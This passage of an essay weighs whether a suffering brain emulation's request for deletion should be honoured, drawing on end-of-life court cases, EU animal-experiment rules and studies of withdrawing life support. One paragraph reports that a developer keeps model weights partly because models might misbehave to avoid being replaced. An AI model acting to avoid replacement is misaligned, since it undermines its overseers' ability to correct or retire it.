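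On Dworkin's view, the directive has no such authority if the emulation is competent, because competent people may change their minds. And if the emulation is a new person, the directive is someone else's instruction. A mother cannot sign away her adult daughter's right to refuse treatment, however alike they are. The directive would still be useful as evidence, since a new person with the donor's memories probably has most of the donor's values, and it may help a guardian who has to decide for a fragment.

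*Death as the extinction of the source of value* suggests a less demanding test than full personal identity. It describes Daniel, a brain-damaged patient who can still feel but has lost the rest of his mental life, and who had earlier asked doctors to stop treatment in such a state. On this account, doctors who stop are honouring his own wish because he is still the same valuer, though damaged. An emulation with large gaps in its memory might pass a similar test if things still matter to it as they did to the donor.

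But Daniel has one living body that connects the man who made the request to the patient in the bed. A file can produce two emulations that both value what the donor valued. If one begs for deletion and the other wants to live, they have an equal claim to be the person who signed the form, and the form's authority alone can't settle both cases. It seems better to treat the donor's instructions as evidence about the emulation's values and to ask the emulation for its own instructions while it is calm and lucid, since those would count whether the emulation is the donor or someone new.

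### If the donor is alive or other copies are running

Current methods require the donor's dead brain, but a gentler scan might one day leave the donor alive. The donor's family would then lose less by a deletion, and nobody could claim that deletion ended the donor's only life, but the emulation could still lose its own future. A living donor could give excellent evidence about what the emulation is likely to value, and could say whether a low mood like the emulation's had ever passed. But the donor would be a poor judge of whether to delete, because some donors would be horrified that someone else has their private memories and others would want to keep the emulation as a spare.

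Other running copies affect *D* and *S* differently. The survey *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about *D*. Some supporters of emulation hold that each copy becomes a distinct person as soon as it branches off, so ending it is a death. Others hold that identity lies mainly in memory, and that deleting a branch may be permissible if the memories persist elsewhere. If *D* is 100 and *S* is 50, the threshold is 67%. If another copy holds nearly everything that matters, *D* might fall to 20, which lowers the threshold to 29%. The threshold stays at 67% on the view that every branch is a distinct person.

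*S* should not be discounted in this way, because a contented copy elsewhere does nothing for the one in pain. This holds even if the copies are exactly alike. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, there would be no objection to copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would add no pain to the world. His second argument is that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere. If brains in identical states shared an experience, nobody could ever cause any pain, which is absurd.

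A laboratory might run an emulation on two computers in step so that one can take over if the other fails. If a program can have experiences, then on Bostrom's view this doubles any suffering. He argues that a second stream of experience appears once the duplicated parts are extensive enough and can compute independently of each other. On his view, doubling each small component and merging the outputs at every step does not create a second stream, so engineers could protect against hardware faults that way without adding a second sufferer.

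Copies can also improve the evidence. If engineers start another copy from the same file with different settings and it shows no distress, the fault is probably repairable, and *q* should fall for the copy that asked to die. But the trial might create a second emulation in agony. If ten copies all ask for deletion, their requests count for less than ten independent requests, because the copies inherited the same scan and perhaps the same fault. One copy also cannot consent for the others once their experiences have diverged.

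### What surveys of experts add

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. For various kinds of computer systems, participants estimated how likely it was that some "could, in principle, have subjective experiences". The median estimate was 88% for brain simulations (mean 81%) and 70% for machine-learning systems.

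The 88% concerns whether *some* brain simulation could be conscious, so it doesn't estimate *c* for the laboratory's particular emulation, which has known damage. Anyone who accepts the 88% should treat it as a ceiling on *c*, because this emulation can't be conscious if no brain simulation could be. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They cite a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind in which the most popular view of consciousness was functionalism, which holds that the right organisation is enough whatever the material. About 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

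On identity, McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival. They invited 46 people between April and June 2025 and heard from 22. They asked respondents about emulation "as a revival option for yourself" and told them to imagine one done as well as possible. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it to be revival with continuity of experience, and 3 leaned that way. Four mostly or fully expected it not to be, 1 leaned toward that view and 1 was unsure.

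Respondents with no interest in biostasis had to imagine how someone they knew who had signed up would answer, so some of these answers may be guesses about other people's opinions. All respondents were picturing an emulation that works, so someone who expects to survive an ideal procedure could, without contradiction, regard a badly damaged emulation as a fragment.

Philosophers are less hopeful about a related case, the teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues quote the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 40% of philosophers considered this death, 35% considered it survival, about 10% were undecided, and 7.5% thought there was no fact of the matter. The copy has a living human brain, so the question is whether copying preserves a person, separate from doubts about computers. Some of the 35% might still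 think an emulation would not be the donor.

Polls like these can't show who is right, since nobody has an emulation to check the answers against. They do show that informed people disagree widely, which is a reason not to set *c* or the probability of survival near 0% or 100%. For the request itself, the split over identity matters more than the split over consciousness. A laboratory can leave *c* almost entirely open and still apply the threshold, but if it deletes an emulation based on a form the donor signed, it is betting that the 40% are wrong.

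## Defaults set by courts, legislatures and developers

Courts regularly decide whether doctors may stop keeping a patient alive when nobody can be sure what the patient would want. Judges seldom put figures on the two possible errors, wrongly ending treatment and wrongly continuing it, but any rule about who must prove what makes one rarer and the other more common. The rules differ a good deal. An English court has allowed doctors to end treatment for a patient whom a Missouri court would probably have kept alive, and European law on laboratory animals requires killing the animal in some cases where the law on patients would forbid killing.

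### Nancy Cruzan and the burden of proof

In January 1983 Nancy Cruzan, aged 25, lost control of her car in Missouri. Paramedics restarted her heart, but her brain had probably gone without oxygen for 12 to 14 minutes. She never regained awareness, and surgeons fitted a feeding tube. Experts testified that she could live for another thirty years. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her, the staff refused without a court's approval, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990).

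A trial judge had sided with the parents, mainly because Cruzan had once told a housemate that she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". Missouri's highest court reversed the decision. It required "clear and convincing" evidence that she would have refused the feeding, and found her remarks too unreliable to meet that standard. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution allows a state to demand such evidence.

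American civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing" standard lies between the two, and courts use it before deporting people, committing them to a mental hospital or ending their parental rights. Judges have quoted a definition of it as "a firm belief or conviction", but nobody has fixed a percentage. If it meant a 75% probability, the threshold formula would imply that the error it guards against is three times as bad as the opposite error. The ordinary civil standard implies that the two are equally bad.

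Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, gave several reasons for the stricter standard. Some families will not protect the patient, and even loving relatives are not entirely disinterested. There may also be nobody in court to argue for keeping the patient alive, since even the lawyer appointed to represent Cruzan believed that stopping the feeding was best for her. These reasons apply at least as strongly to a laboratory that pays for an emulation's computers and may have caused its distress.

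Rehnquist also argued that a court's mistaken refusal to stop treatment might later be corrected or cut short, because medicine may advance, new evidence of the patient's wishes may turn up, the law may change, or the patient may die unexpectedly. He wrote that a mistaken withdrawal, however, is "not susceptible of correction". Most of this applies to an emulation too, since engineers may find a repair and the donor's papers may reveal more about what the donor valued. But an emulation does not fall ill, so no unexpected death would cut short a mistaken refusal to delete it.

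Justice William Brennan replied in dissent that, from the patient's point of view, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". Wrongly continuing treatment prolongs a degraded existence and the family's suffering, and it spoils the memory the patient leaves behind. Granting the wish later cannot undo that harm. He also thought a court should consider the hope of a cure only by asking whether the patient would have wanted to wait for one, not as a reason to make her wait.

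Brennan also objected to the phrase "status quo", arguing that tube feeding was the status quo only because Missouri allowed hospitals to continue it over a family's protests. Without that choice, Cruzan would have died of her injuries. His objection is stronger for an emulation, because the laboratory itself keeps the program running.

Brennan also thought the rule was one-sided, because nobody had to prove that Cruzan would have wanted the feeding to continue. If the evidence showed a 70% chance that a patient would refuse treatment, the treatment would still continue under a 75% standard, even though it was more than twice as likely to be unwanted as wanted. The majority could accept that result by holding that wrongly withdrawing treatment is much worse than wrongly continuing it. Brennan denied that a state was entitled to make that judgement, because he thought the state had no legitimate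 interest in treating Cruzan until someone established that she would have chosen treatment.

His alternative was to appoint an independent guardian to look for further evidence and question everyone who knew her. This would serve an emulation well, because an investigator with access to the laboratory's records might learn whether anyone is working on a repair. A higher standard of proof only changes what happens if that remains unknown.

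Brennan called the discovery of new evidence "more hypothetical than plausible". Within months of the ruling, Cruzan's parents presented more evidence, Missouri withdrew from the case, and a county judge found the standard met. Cruzan died on 26 December 1990, twelve days after doctors removed her feeding tube. If the earlier refusal was a mistake, the courts corrected it, as Rehnquist had said they might. But the removal came almost two and a half years after the trial judge first gave permission. Cruzan was probably unaware of the delay, whereas an emulation in distress would live through all of it, which would amount to about 24 years if it ran at ten times the ordinary speed.

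### Robert Wendland and patients who are conscious

In *Conservatorship of Wendland* (2001), the California Supreme Court extended the argument to a patient who might have suffered from a mistaken refusal. Robert Wendland crashed his truck in 1993 and woke from a months-long coma with severe brain damage. At his best he could catch a ball, turn pages and pick out a block of the right colour, but he could not speak, and doctors expected no further mental recovery. His wife Rose approved surgery to replace a dislodged feeding tube three times, then refused the fourth time. The hospital's 20-member ethics committee backed her unanimously without speaking to his mother or sister, who then went to court to stop her.

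The judges held that Rose, as Wendland's legal guardian, could end the feeding only with clear and convincing evidence either that he would have refused it or that ending it was in his best interest. They limited this rule to conscious patients who have neither left formal instructions nor appointed someone to decide for them. Rose's evidence consisted mainly of remarks Wendland had made when her father was dying and after a bout of drinking. He had said he would not want to live "like a vegetable", which did not describe his condition after the accident.

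In 1997 Wendland's doctor asked him questions using a board on which he could indicate yes or no. He signalled that he was in pain, wanted no more therapy and wanted to be left alone. When the doctor asked, "Do you want to die?", he did not answer. The doctor could not tell how much he understood, but the California Supreme Court found the silence difficult to ignore. The emulation in the laboratory has answered that question several times, so its wish is much better documented than Wendland's or Cruzan's. The doubt is mostly about whether its mind is sound enough for the wish to settle the matter.

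The judges granted that Wendland might experience his care as an unwanted intrusion and its end as a release, but they still decided against Rose: "The decision to treat is reversible. The decision to withdraw treatment is not." Brennan's reply to Rehnquist is stronger here, because Wendland was conscious and may have hated his care for years. He died while the judges were considering the case, roughly six years after Rose first refused the surgery. The California Supreme Court ruled anyway, explaining that such disputes are important, can recur and tend to escape review.

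Other states had been just as cautious. In Michigan, Michael Martin's wife could not stop his treatment, although he had earlier demanded that she never let him live "on machines". After his injury, he had once signalled "no" when asked whether there were times when he did not want to go on living. In Wisconsin, a woman with Alzheimer's disease had said before her illness that she would rather die of cancer than lose her mind, but the judges found this too vague. The state already let guardians end treatment for patients in a vegetative state, but its highest court would not extend that power to conscious patients. Yet consciousness also allows a patient to suffer, and Wilkinson and colleagues count it as a possible reason for letting the patient die.

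New Jersey's judges took more account of suffering. According to the California Supreme Court's summary of *Matter of Conroy* (1985), they made the evidence required depend on the patient's pain.

| Condition of the patient | Evidence needed that the patient would have refused |
|---|---|
| Pain so severe, recurrent and unavoidable that treatment would be inhumane | None |
| Unavoidable but less severe pain, in a life whose burdens clearly outweigh its benefits | Some trustworthy evidence |
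| Any other condition | Clear proof |

The threshold formula gives the same pattern, since a larger *S* lowers the confidence needed. The word "unavoidable" would be hard to apply to an emulation in agony, because engineers who do not know what causes the distress cannot be sure that nothing will relieve it. If "unavoidable" requires proof that no repair will ever be possible, no emulation would qualify. A better test would be whether anyone can relieve the distress within a period that the emulation could reasonably be expected to bear.

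### When the patient can speak

A competent adult who can say what they want is in a much stronger position than Cruzan and Wendland, who could not. In 1993 California's highest court held that even a prisoner, paralysed in all four limbs, could refuse the food and water that kept him alive without having to prove that dying was good for him.

A high standard of proof can also protect a refusal. California courts have required clear and convincing evidence that patients cannot decide for themselves before doctors may give them electroconvulsive therapy against their will. If an emulation had this protection, the laboratory would have to prove it incompetent before overruling it.

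Suppose the strict standard requires a probability of 75%, and assessors think there is a 60% chance that the emulation is competent. If the emulation must prove competence, it fails and keeps running. If the laboratory must prove incompetence, the laboratory fails and the emulation is deleted. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, and the exact level of the standard makes no difference unless it drops to 60% or below.

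A damaged emulation arguably should not get as strong a presumption of competence as a human adult. Courts presume that adults are competent partly because most of them are, but nobody knows how many emulations with large memory gaps would be. This uncertainty matters less if the emulation is only asking the laboratory to stop running it, because a mistake about its competence could be corrected if someone keeps the file and is willing to start it again.

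The right in these American cases is a right to refuse treatment, not a right to be killed, and erasing an emulation's file goes further than switching it off. A judge who followed the cases closely might therefore order the laboratory to stop the emulation but keep its file. Even an order to stop the emulation would stretch the law, because Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion in *Cruzan* based the right largely on freedom from physical intrusion, and an emulation has no body to intrude on. However, her remark that a patient kept alive unwillingly may feel "a captive of the machinery" applies almost literally to an emulation.

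### What rebuts the presumption for life in England

English judges ask whether treatment is in the patient's best interests. They strongly presume that it is in the patient's interests to stay alive, but other considerations can outweigh this presumption. Relatives do not have to meet a special standard of proof like Missouri's.

In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed doctors to stop feeding Tony Bland, a young man left in a vegetative state by the crush at Hillsborough football stadium. Bland had left no instructions. The Lords reasoned that treatment gave him no benefit, since he was unaware of everything and had no prospect of recovery. They also said that giving him a lethal injection would have been murder.

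*W v M* (2011) concerned a woman, M, who had been minimally conscious for years after a brain infection. Her family said she had earlier spoken of not wanting to live in such a state. Mr Justice Baker refused to let doctors stop feeding her. He found that she had some enjoyable experiences, gave her past remarks little weight because they did not address her actual situation, and treated the preservation of life as decisive.

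In *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), the patient was also minimally conscious, but the judge allowed treatment to end. Paul Briggs, who had been injured in a motorcycle crash the year before, had not signed an advance refusal of treatment. His wife and other relatives described his values in enough detail to persuade Mr Justice Charles that Briggs would have refused further treatment, and the judge gave that conclusion more weight than the presumption in favour of preserving life.

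The courts set aside the presumption in Bland's case because life brought him no benefit, and in Briggs's because of what he would have chosen. *Bland* is a poor guide to an emulation in distress. It would support switching off an emulation that felt nothing, but a request for deletion is urgent only if the emulation does feel something. M's case is closer, because a judge who counted her pleasant experiences in favour of continuing would presumably count unrelieved misery against it. *Briggs* would help an emulation whose donor had held firm views about such a life, but only if the emulation shares the donor's values.

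England and Missouri would also differ in how they treat a request from an incompetent emulation. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding for an incompetent adult must consider that person's present wishes and feelings as well as past ones. As Brennan described Missouri's rule, the state accepted only what patients had said while competent as evidence for ending treatment. If damage had left an emulation incompetent from the moment it first ran, a court applying that rule would not count its requests for deletion as evidence, however often it made them. This seems plainly wrong, because even a confused plea is evidence of how the emulation feels now.

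### Paying for a life prolonged by mistake

The rules described so far set out what should happen to a patient. Compensation rules affect what hospitals and laboratories do when no judge is involved, because those rules determine which mistake is expensive.

Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, considered wrongful continuation in *Kein Schadensersatz wegen unterlassenem Behandlungsabbruch bei krankheitsbedingtem Leiden* (2019). The patient had advanced dementia and had been fed by tube since 2006. By 2008 he could no longer communicate. In the last 21 months of his life he had recurrent fevers, breathing trouble, pressure sores and four bouts of pneumonia. He had left no directive, and nobody could establish what he would have wanted. His son sued the family doctor, arguing that from 2010 at the latest the feeding had only prolonged his father's suffering.

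A Munich appeal court awarded the son €40,000 because the doctor had failed to discuss with the father's guardian whether to continue. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned the award. Finding damage requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and here the alternative to a life of suffering was death. The court held that nobody else may judge the worth of a human life, so a court may not treat its continuation as damage, even if the patient thought his life not worth living. It added that human beings cannot know whether a life of suffering is worse than death. It also rejected the son's claim for €52,952 in care costs, since a doctor's duties at the end of life are not meant to preserve an inheritance. *Arzthaftung für hinausgezögerten Tod?* reports that the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the son's complaint in 2022.

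The judges effectively set the compensation for *S* at zero, but they also affirmed that a patient's known or presumed wish to stop treatment is binding, even if recovery is possible. They left open whether a patient treated against such a wish could claim compensation for the violation.

Ohio's highest court faced that question in 1996. Edward Winter, an elderly man, had told his doctor that he did not want to be resuscitated, but a nurse revived him. He soon had a stroke that left him partly paralysed until he died. The court rejected his estate's claim for "wrongful living". The estate could recover at most a token sum for the unwanted physical contact.

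More recent plaintiffs have done better. In 2016 Georgia's highest court let a suit proceed against a hospital that had put a 91-year-old woman on a ventilator despite her written directive. In 2019 a Montana jury awarded more than $400,000, roughly half for medical costs and half for pain, over the resuscitation of Rodney Knoepfle, who had a do-not-resuscitate order. The Montana verdict is consistent with the German ruling, because Knoepfle had refused resuscitation in advance and the German patient's wishes were unknown. But the jury awarded damages for suffering that Knoepfle experienced only because he was still alive, and the German judges had said such suffering could not be separated from life itself.

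Such rules could easily determine what a laboratory does. Suppose it would owe €1 million for a wrongful deletion and nothing for a wrongful continuation, and *q* is 95%. Deleting the emulation then has an expected cost of €50,000 and refusing costs nothing, so the laboratory's lawyers will advise refusal. If wrongful continuation cost €100,000, refusing would have an expected cost of €95,000 and they would advise deletion. A fairly small penalty for wrongful continuation can therefore change the decision when the evidence for deletion is strong.

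The German reasoning would not protect every laboratory. It rested partly on the fact that the patient could not have lived on with less suffering, and the suffering came from his illness. An emulation's distress may come from a bad scan, and the laboratory might have relieved it by changing a setting or slowing the model down. Its suffering would then be separable from its life, and compensating it would not require anyone to say that it would be better off dead. (All of this assumes that the emulation, or someone acting for it, could sue. No legal system currently treats a computer model as a person.)

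### The opposite default for laboratory animals

Article 17 of the European Union's Directive 2010/63, which governs experiments on animals, reverses the default of preserving life. At the end of an experiment, a vet or another competent person decides whether to keep the animal alive. It must be killed if it is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain, suffering or distress, or to be left with lasting harm of that degree.

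The rule does not require certainty, extreme pain or proof that the animal would prefer to die. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, the rule treats wrongful killing as no worse than leaving an animal in moderate pain. One possible justification is that an animal loses less by dying than a person does. Another is that an animal cannot tell anyone whether it would put up with pain to live longer. A third is that laboratories cause much of the pain and may be tempted to keep using a suffering animal.

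As worded, the directive covers living non-human vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so it would not apply to emulations. But under Sandberg's principle of analogy, an emulated mouse should be treated like a biological one, so a laboratory that left the emulation in lasting distress would be doing something the directive forbids with biological mice.

A human emulation that can hold a conversation belongs under the human rule in the respects that matter most. It can say whether it would accept more pain for a chance of recovery, so nobody needs to guess. It can also have plans, and a good future could be worth as much to it as to any other person. But its situation is more like a laboratory animal's than a patient's, because the laboratory created it for research, probably caused its distress, and profits from what it learns by keeping the emulation running. These facts make the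 laboratory more responsible for relieving the distress and are a reason to give the decision to someone outside it, but they don't make deletion less of a loss.

If the human rule is applied to emulations, a laboratory might refuse to delete a human emulation that is in lasting distress and asks to be deleted, even though it would have to end the life of a mouse in equal distress. Oddly, the emulation's greater abilities would leave it worse off. That can be justified if the emulation has much more to lose, but only when it has a real chance of good years ahead.

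Neither rule suits a fragment that cannot speak and never had wishes of its own. In a New York case that Brennan describes, judges refused to let a man's blood transfusions be stopped, because his lifelong intellectual disability meant he had never made a competent choice about treatment. They noted that the transfusions caused him no substantial pain. But a rule based only on his earlier wishes would have kept him on them even if they had been agonising, because he could never have formed a competent wish to stop. The animal rule would end a fragment's suffering, but it might also lead to deletion over moderate distress that engineers could soon repair. New Jersey's exception for severe and unavoidable pain seems better than either, because it requires no evidence of past wishes and applies only when the pain cannot be relieved.

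Rules for human research subjects offer another model. Under the Nuremberg Code of 1947, subjects should be free to end an experiment if continuing seems impossible to them. A patient who leaves a drug trial can go home. An emulation may have no existence outside the experiment, so leaving would mean that the laboratory stops running it. The code gives the emulation a strong claim to be stopped, but it does not cover what should happen to the file.

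### A developer's promise to keep its models

Developers can also set defaults. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It cited the risk that models might misbehave to avoid being replaced, some users' attachment to particular models, the research value of old models, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The company promised only to store the weights, without necessarily running the models, so its default is closer to pausing an emulation than to refusing its request for deletion.

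### What a ruling can settle

The majority in *Cruzan* decided only that Missouri was allowed to put the risk of error on those who want to end treatment. Other states remained free to choose differently. Four justices thought that even allowing Missouri's rule went too far. English judges adopted a different rule for similar patients, without claiming to know more about how often doctors or relatives are mistaken.

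Rulings are therefore good evidence of how institutions distribute the risk of error, but weak evidence that they do it well. Rehnquist only needed to show that a wrongful refusal could be corrected later. A 5–4 vote cannot settle the factual questions of whether such refusals usually are corrected and what patients go through in the meantime.

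## Studies of patients: how often each error happens and how bad it is

Rehnquist thought courts could correct a mistaken refusal to end treatment, and Brennan thought such a mistake caused irreversible harm. Neither had much evidence about how often patients recover, or how people feel about living with severe injuries. Researchers have since collected some, mostly from patients with brain damage. They know much more about patients who may have died too soon than about patients whom doctors kept alive too long.

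### Patients who died after doctors stopped treatment

Up to 70% of people who die of a brain injury in hospital die because their doctors stop treatment or never start it, according to *Burying our mistakes*, an article on uncertain prognosis. Researchers cannot observe whether a patient who died would have recovered with more treatment, so they look for similar patients whose treatment continued.

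Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, did this with records from TRACK-TBI, an American study of traumatic brain injury. The records covered 1,392 patients in intensive care at 18 trauma centres, according to Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). The researchers used details such as age and injury severity to calculate how likely each patient's doctors were to withdraw treatment. They then paired patients who died after treatment was withdrawn with patients who had been about as likely to lose treatment but kept it.

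Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 90 patients, half of them within five and a half days of the injury, and the researchers matched 80 of them with patients whose treatment continued. They followed 56 of the comparison patients to six months, by which time 31 had died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of all 56, had regained at least partial independence. Most of the 56 therefore died or stayed dependent on others even with continued treatment. Among the matched patients whose doctors had been most likely to withdraw treatment, nobody had regained partial independence at six months, but a few had by twelve months.

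Matching can only account for recorded differences between patients. A family may insist on continuing treatment because they felt the patient squeeze a hand, and a doctor may advise stopping for a reason that isn't in the database. If the patients who kept their treatment were healthier in ways that weren't recorded, the study overestimates the chance that patients who died after treatment stopped would have recovered. Leaving out the ten unmatched patients would also inflate that estimate if they were the most badly injured.

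Not every one of these deaths was a mistake, even among patients who could have recovered. Some may have told their families that they would not want to live with a severe disability. The study estimates who could have regained some independence, but whether stopping treatment was wrong also depends on what each patient would have accepted.

A later study followed more than 500 people with severe traumatic brain injury for longer (UPMC 2026). More than a third of those who were fully dependent at three months could spend at least eight hours a day on their own by two years, and some patients were still improving in the second year. UPMC, the Pittsburgh hospital group that reported these results, has an interest in good news about its own care, and its neurosurgeons helped to lead the study. The patients also all came from one centre. Still, the finding agrees with the late recoveries that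 Sanders reported.

In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), lead researcher Shawn Eagle explains that patients who do well often don't start following commands until about two weeks after the injury, whereas doctors often withdraw treatment within three days. This is close to the ideal case for waiting, because doctors know roughly when they will learn more and the wait is short compared with the years a patient might gain. Eagle accepts that withdrawal is sometimes right, but asks for more time when there are signs that a patient may recover.

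### How a prognosis can cause the death that confirms it

Doctors learn which signs predict death partly by watching which patients die. If they stop treating patients who show one of these signs, those patients die, and the sign looks even more reliable. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

In a hypothetical hospital, 100 comatose patients have the same worrying sign on a scan, and 20 of them would recover if treatment continued. The doctors believe the sign is nearly always fatal, so they stop treating 90 of the patients. Of the other ten, two recover. The hospital's records show two recoveries in 100, so the sign appears to be right 98% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. A new doctor who consults those records will stop treatment with more confidence than the first doctors had, and more cases won't correct the figure while the practice stays the same.

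Researchers can avoid this circularity by studying places where doctors rarely stop treatment. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for people who were comatose after a cardiac arrest, in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had stopped treatment more than three days after the arrest because the brain seemed too badly damaged, and looked for similar patients in South Korea and Italy whose treatment had continued.

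European guidelines advise doctors to expect a poor outcome only when a patient has at least two of several signs, including certain findings on brain scans and the absence of a normal brain response when doctors stimulate a nerve. In this study, doctors continued treating the matched controls, and none of the 202 who had two or more signs recovered well enough to be independent in everyday activities. This suggests that the prediction of a poor outcome was not self-fulfilling for patients with these signs.

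The results were very different once the researchers included patients with fewer signs. Of all the matched controls, 18% in South Korea and 26% in Italy were independent six months later, compared with at most one of the patients whose treatment had stopped. All of those recoveries were among controls with one sign or none, so about 40% of such controls recovered well, although doctors had stopped treating similar patients.

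Lagebrant and colleagues also estimated what would have happened to the whole group of 497 if treatment had continued. (The Korean comparison leaves out one patient with missing data.)

| If treatment had continued | Estimate from Korean patients | Estimate from Italian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at six months | 88 | 85 |
| Alive with severe disability | 61 | 95 |
| Dead anyway | 347 | 317 |

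This evidence is unusually useful because it includes counts of both errors. Stopping treatment prevented about one good recovery for each patient it spared from surviving with severe disability. These withdrawals did far more harm than good if losing a good recovery is nine times as bad as surviving with severe disability, but the harm and good were roughly equal if the two are equally bad.

Doctors could have avoided nearly all the harm by following the guidelines, without anyone having to agree on the ratio of *D* to *S*. For the 303 patients with two or more signs, stopping treatment prevented no good recoveries and an estimated 69 survivals with severe disability. The estimates are less certain than they look in the table, because the Korean and Italian patients differed from the others in the causes of their arrests and few of them had a very high risk of losing treatment.

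For *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues had 38 specialists review the records of 1,431 patients at one centre who had died after a cardiac arrest, either because doctors limited treatment or because their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. In 64% of the cases, at least one specialist thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital. At least one specialist put the chance at 10% or more in only 14% of the cases.

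The 64% is less alarming than it sounds because 1% is a very low bar. By the threshold formula, a 1% chance of recovery justifies continuing only if wrongful ending is at least 99 times as bad as wrongful continuation. It is more troubling that the specialists disagreed in almost half the cases about whether the chance of recovery reached 1%. They also knew that every patient had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders. A laboratory should therefore be wary of asking only its own engineers whether an emulation could have recovered.

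### Awareness that doctors cannot see at the bedside

Researchers have also tried to find out how many patients have cognitive motor dissociation. Patients with this condition, like the two asked to imagine playing tennis, seem to follow instructions only on a brain scan.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres tested 353 adults between 2006 and 2023, using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, or EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp. Staff asked patients to keep up a task for minutes, such as imagining opening and closing a hand. Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on a scan or an EEG, compared with 10% to 20% in earlier studies.

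The true rate could be higher. The centres set strict statistical thresholds to avoid mistaking random activity for an answer, which made real answers easier to miss. The tests found a response in only 38% of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. If the tests missed the same proportion of the silent patients who could follow commands, and gave no false positives, about 65% of all the silent patients would have been able to follow commands.

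That figure is unreliable because silent patients may differ from the others and the tests may sometimes give false alarms. The fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than expected by chance, which is worrying if both are meant to detect the same thing. The rates also ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Most of the patients had survived for months and reached a specialised hospital, so they may have been more resilient than unresponsive patients in general.

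Even a clear response shows only that a patient can follow an instruction. *From detection to decision* points out that researchers normally check their measures of consciousness against people's reports of their experience, which these patients cannot give. An emulation gives plenty of reports, but they leave the same doubt about whether it is conscious.

The study shows that a person's silence is poor evidence that they are unaware, but it doesn't show whether hidden awareness is a reason to continue treatment or to end it.

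### Treatment that patients had refused

To count patients whom doctors wrongly kept alive, researchers need to know what the patients wanted. Some seriously ill Americans have a form called a POLST (Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment), which turns their wishes about resuscitation and intensive care into medical orders.

Robert Lee and colleagues (2020, *JAMA*) studied 1,818 people with such forms and chronic illnesses who had been in hospital in the last six months of their lives. Of these, 1,162 had forms asking for comfort care only or for limited treatment, and 38% of that group received intensive care that seemed to conflict with the form. Patients with cancer were less likely to receive such care, and people who came in after an injury were more likely to. This may be because doctors follow a form more easily when they have had time to talk about it, and overlook it in an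 emergency.

Some conflicts are not mistakes. A frightened patient may change their mind in the ambulance, or a doctor may reasonably treat a problem that the form did not foresee. *Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents* cites earlier work in which doctors generally followed patients' wishes when they knew them, and a review that found less intensive care near the end of life among patients whose forms limited treatment. A form can make unwanted treatment rarer and still fail in more than a third of cases.

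Comparing the 38% with the recovery rates above doesn't show that wrongful continuation is the more common error, because most of Lee's patients were dying of chronic illness, and for many the unwanted care may have lasted only days. The larger number of studies on early withdrawal doesn't show that early withdrawal is more common either.

Researchers seldom count wrongful continuation, partly because a patient wrongly kept alive appears in the records as a survivor, whereas a wrongful ending produces a death with a date and a recorded cause. Counting wrongful continuations also requires a written record of what the patient wanted, and many patients, like Nancy Cruzan and Robert Wendland, leave no more than a few remarks.

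The scales used to measure recovery also hide the error. Sanders used scales that rank patients by what they can do, with death as the worst result, as did Lagebrant and colleagues. On such a scale, survival in constant pain always scores better than death, so a study that uses one cannot show that a patient would have been better off dying. To estimate *S*, a researcher would have to ask about pain, distress and whether the patient was glad to be alive.

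Patients in pain may be unable to say so, or may not say so even when they can. People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and usually communicate by moving their eyes. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 participants reported pain. Most of them had not told the clinical staff, so a hospital that counted only complaints would have missed most of the patients in pain.

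Nurses sometimes notice what the records leave out. Moral distress is the strain of taking part in something one believes is wrong. *Surrogate Wars* reports that one of its most common causes is having to continue, at a family's insistence, aggressive treatment that seems bad for the patient. So staff often believe they are prolonging a life wrongly. They may be misjudging the patients, though, because healthy people are often wrong about what it is like to live with a severe disability.

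### What people fear and what patients report

Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) asked 180 hospital patients with serious illnesses to compare various conditions with death. Most rated incontinence, being unable to get out of bed and depending on a breathing machine as equal to death or worse. They were old and ill enough to take the question seriously, but most were still predicting how they would feel in these conditions.

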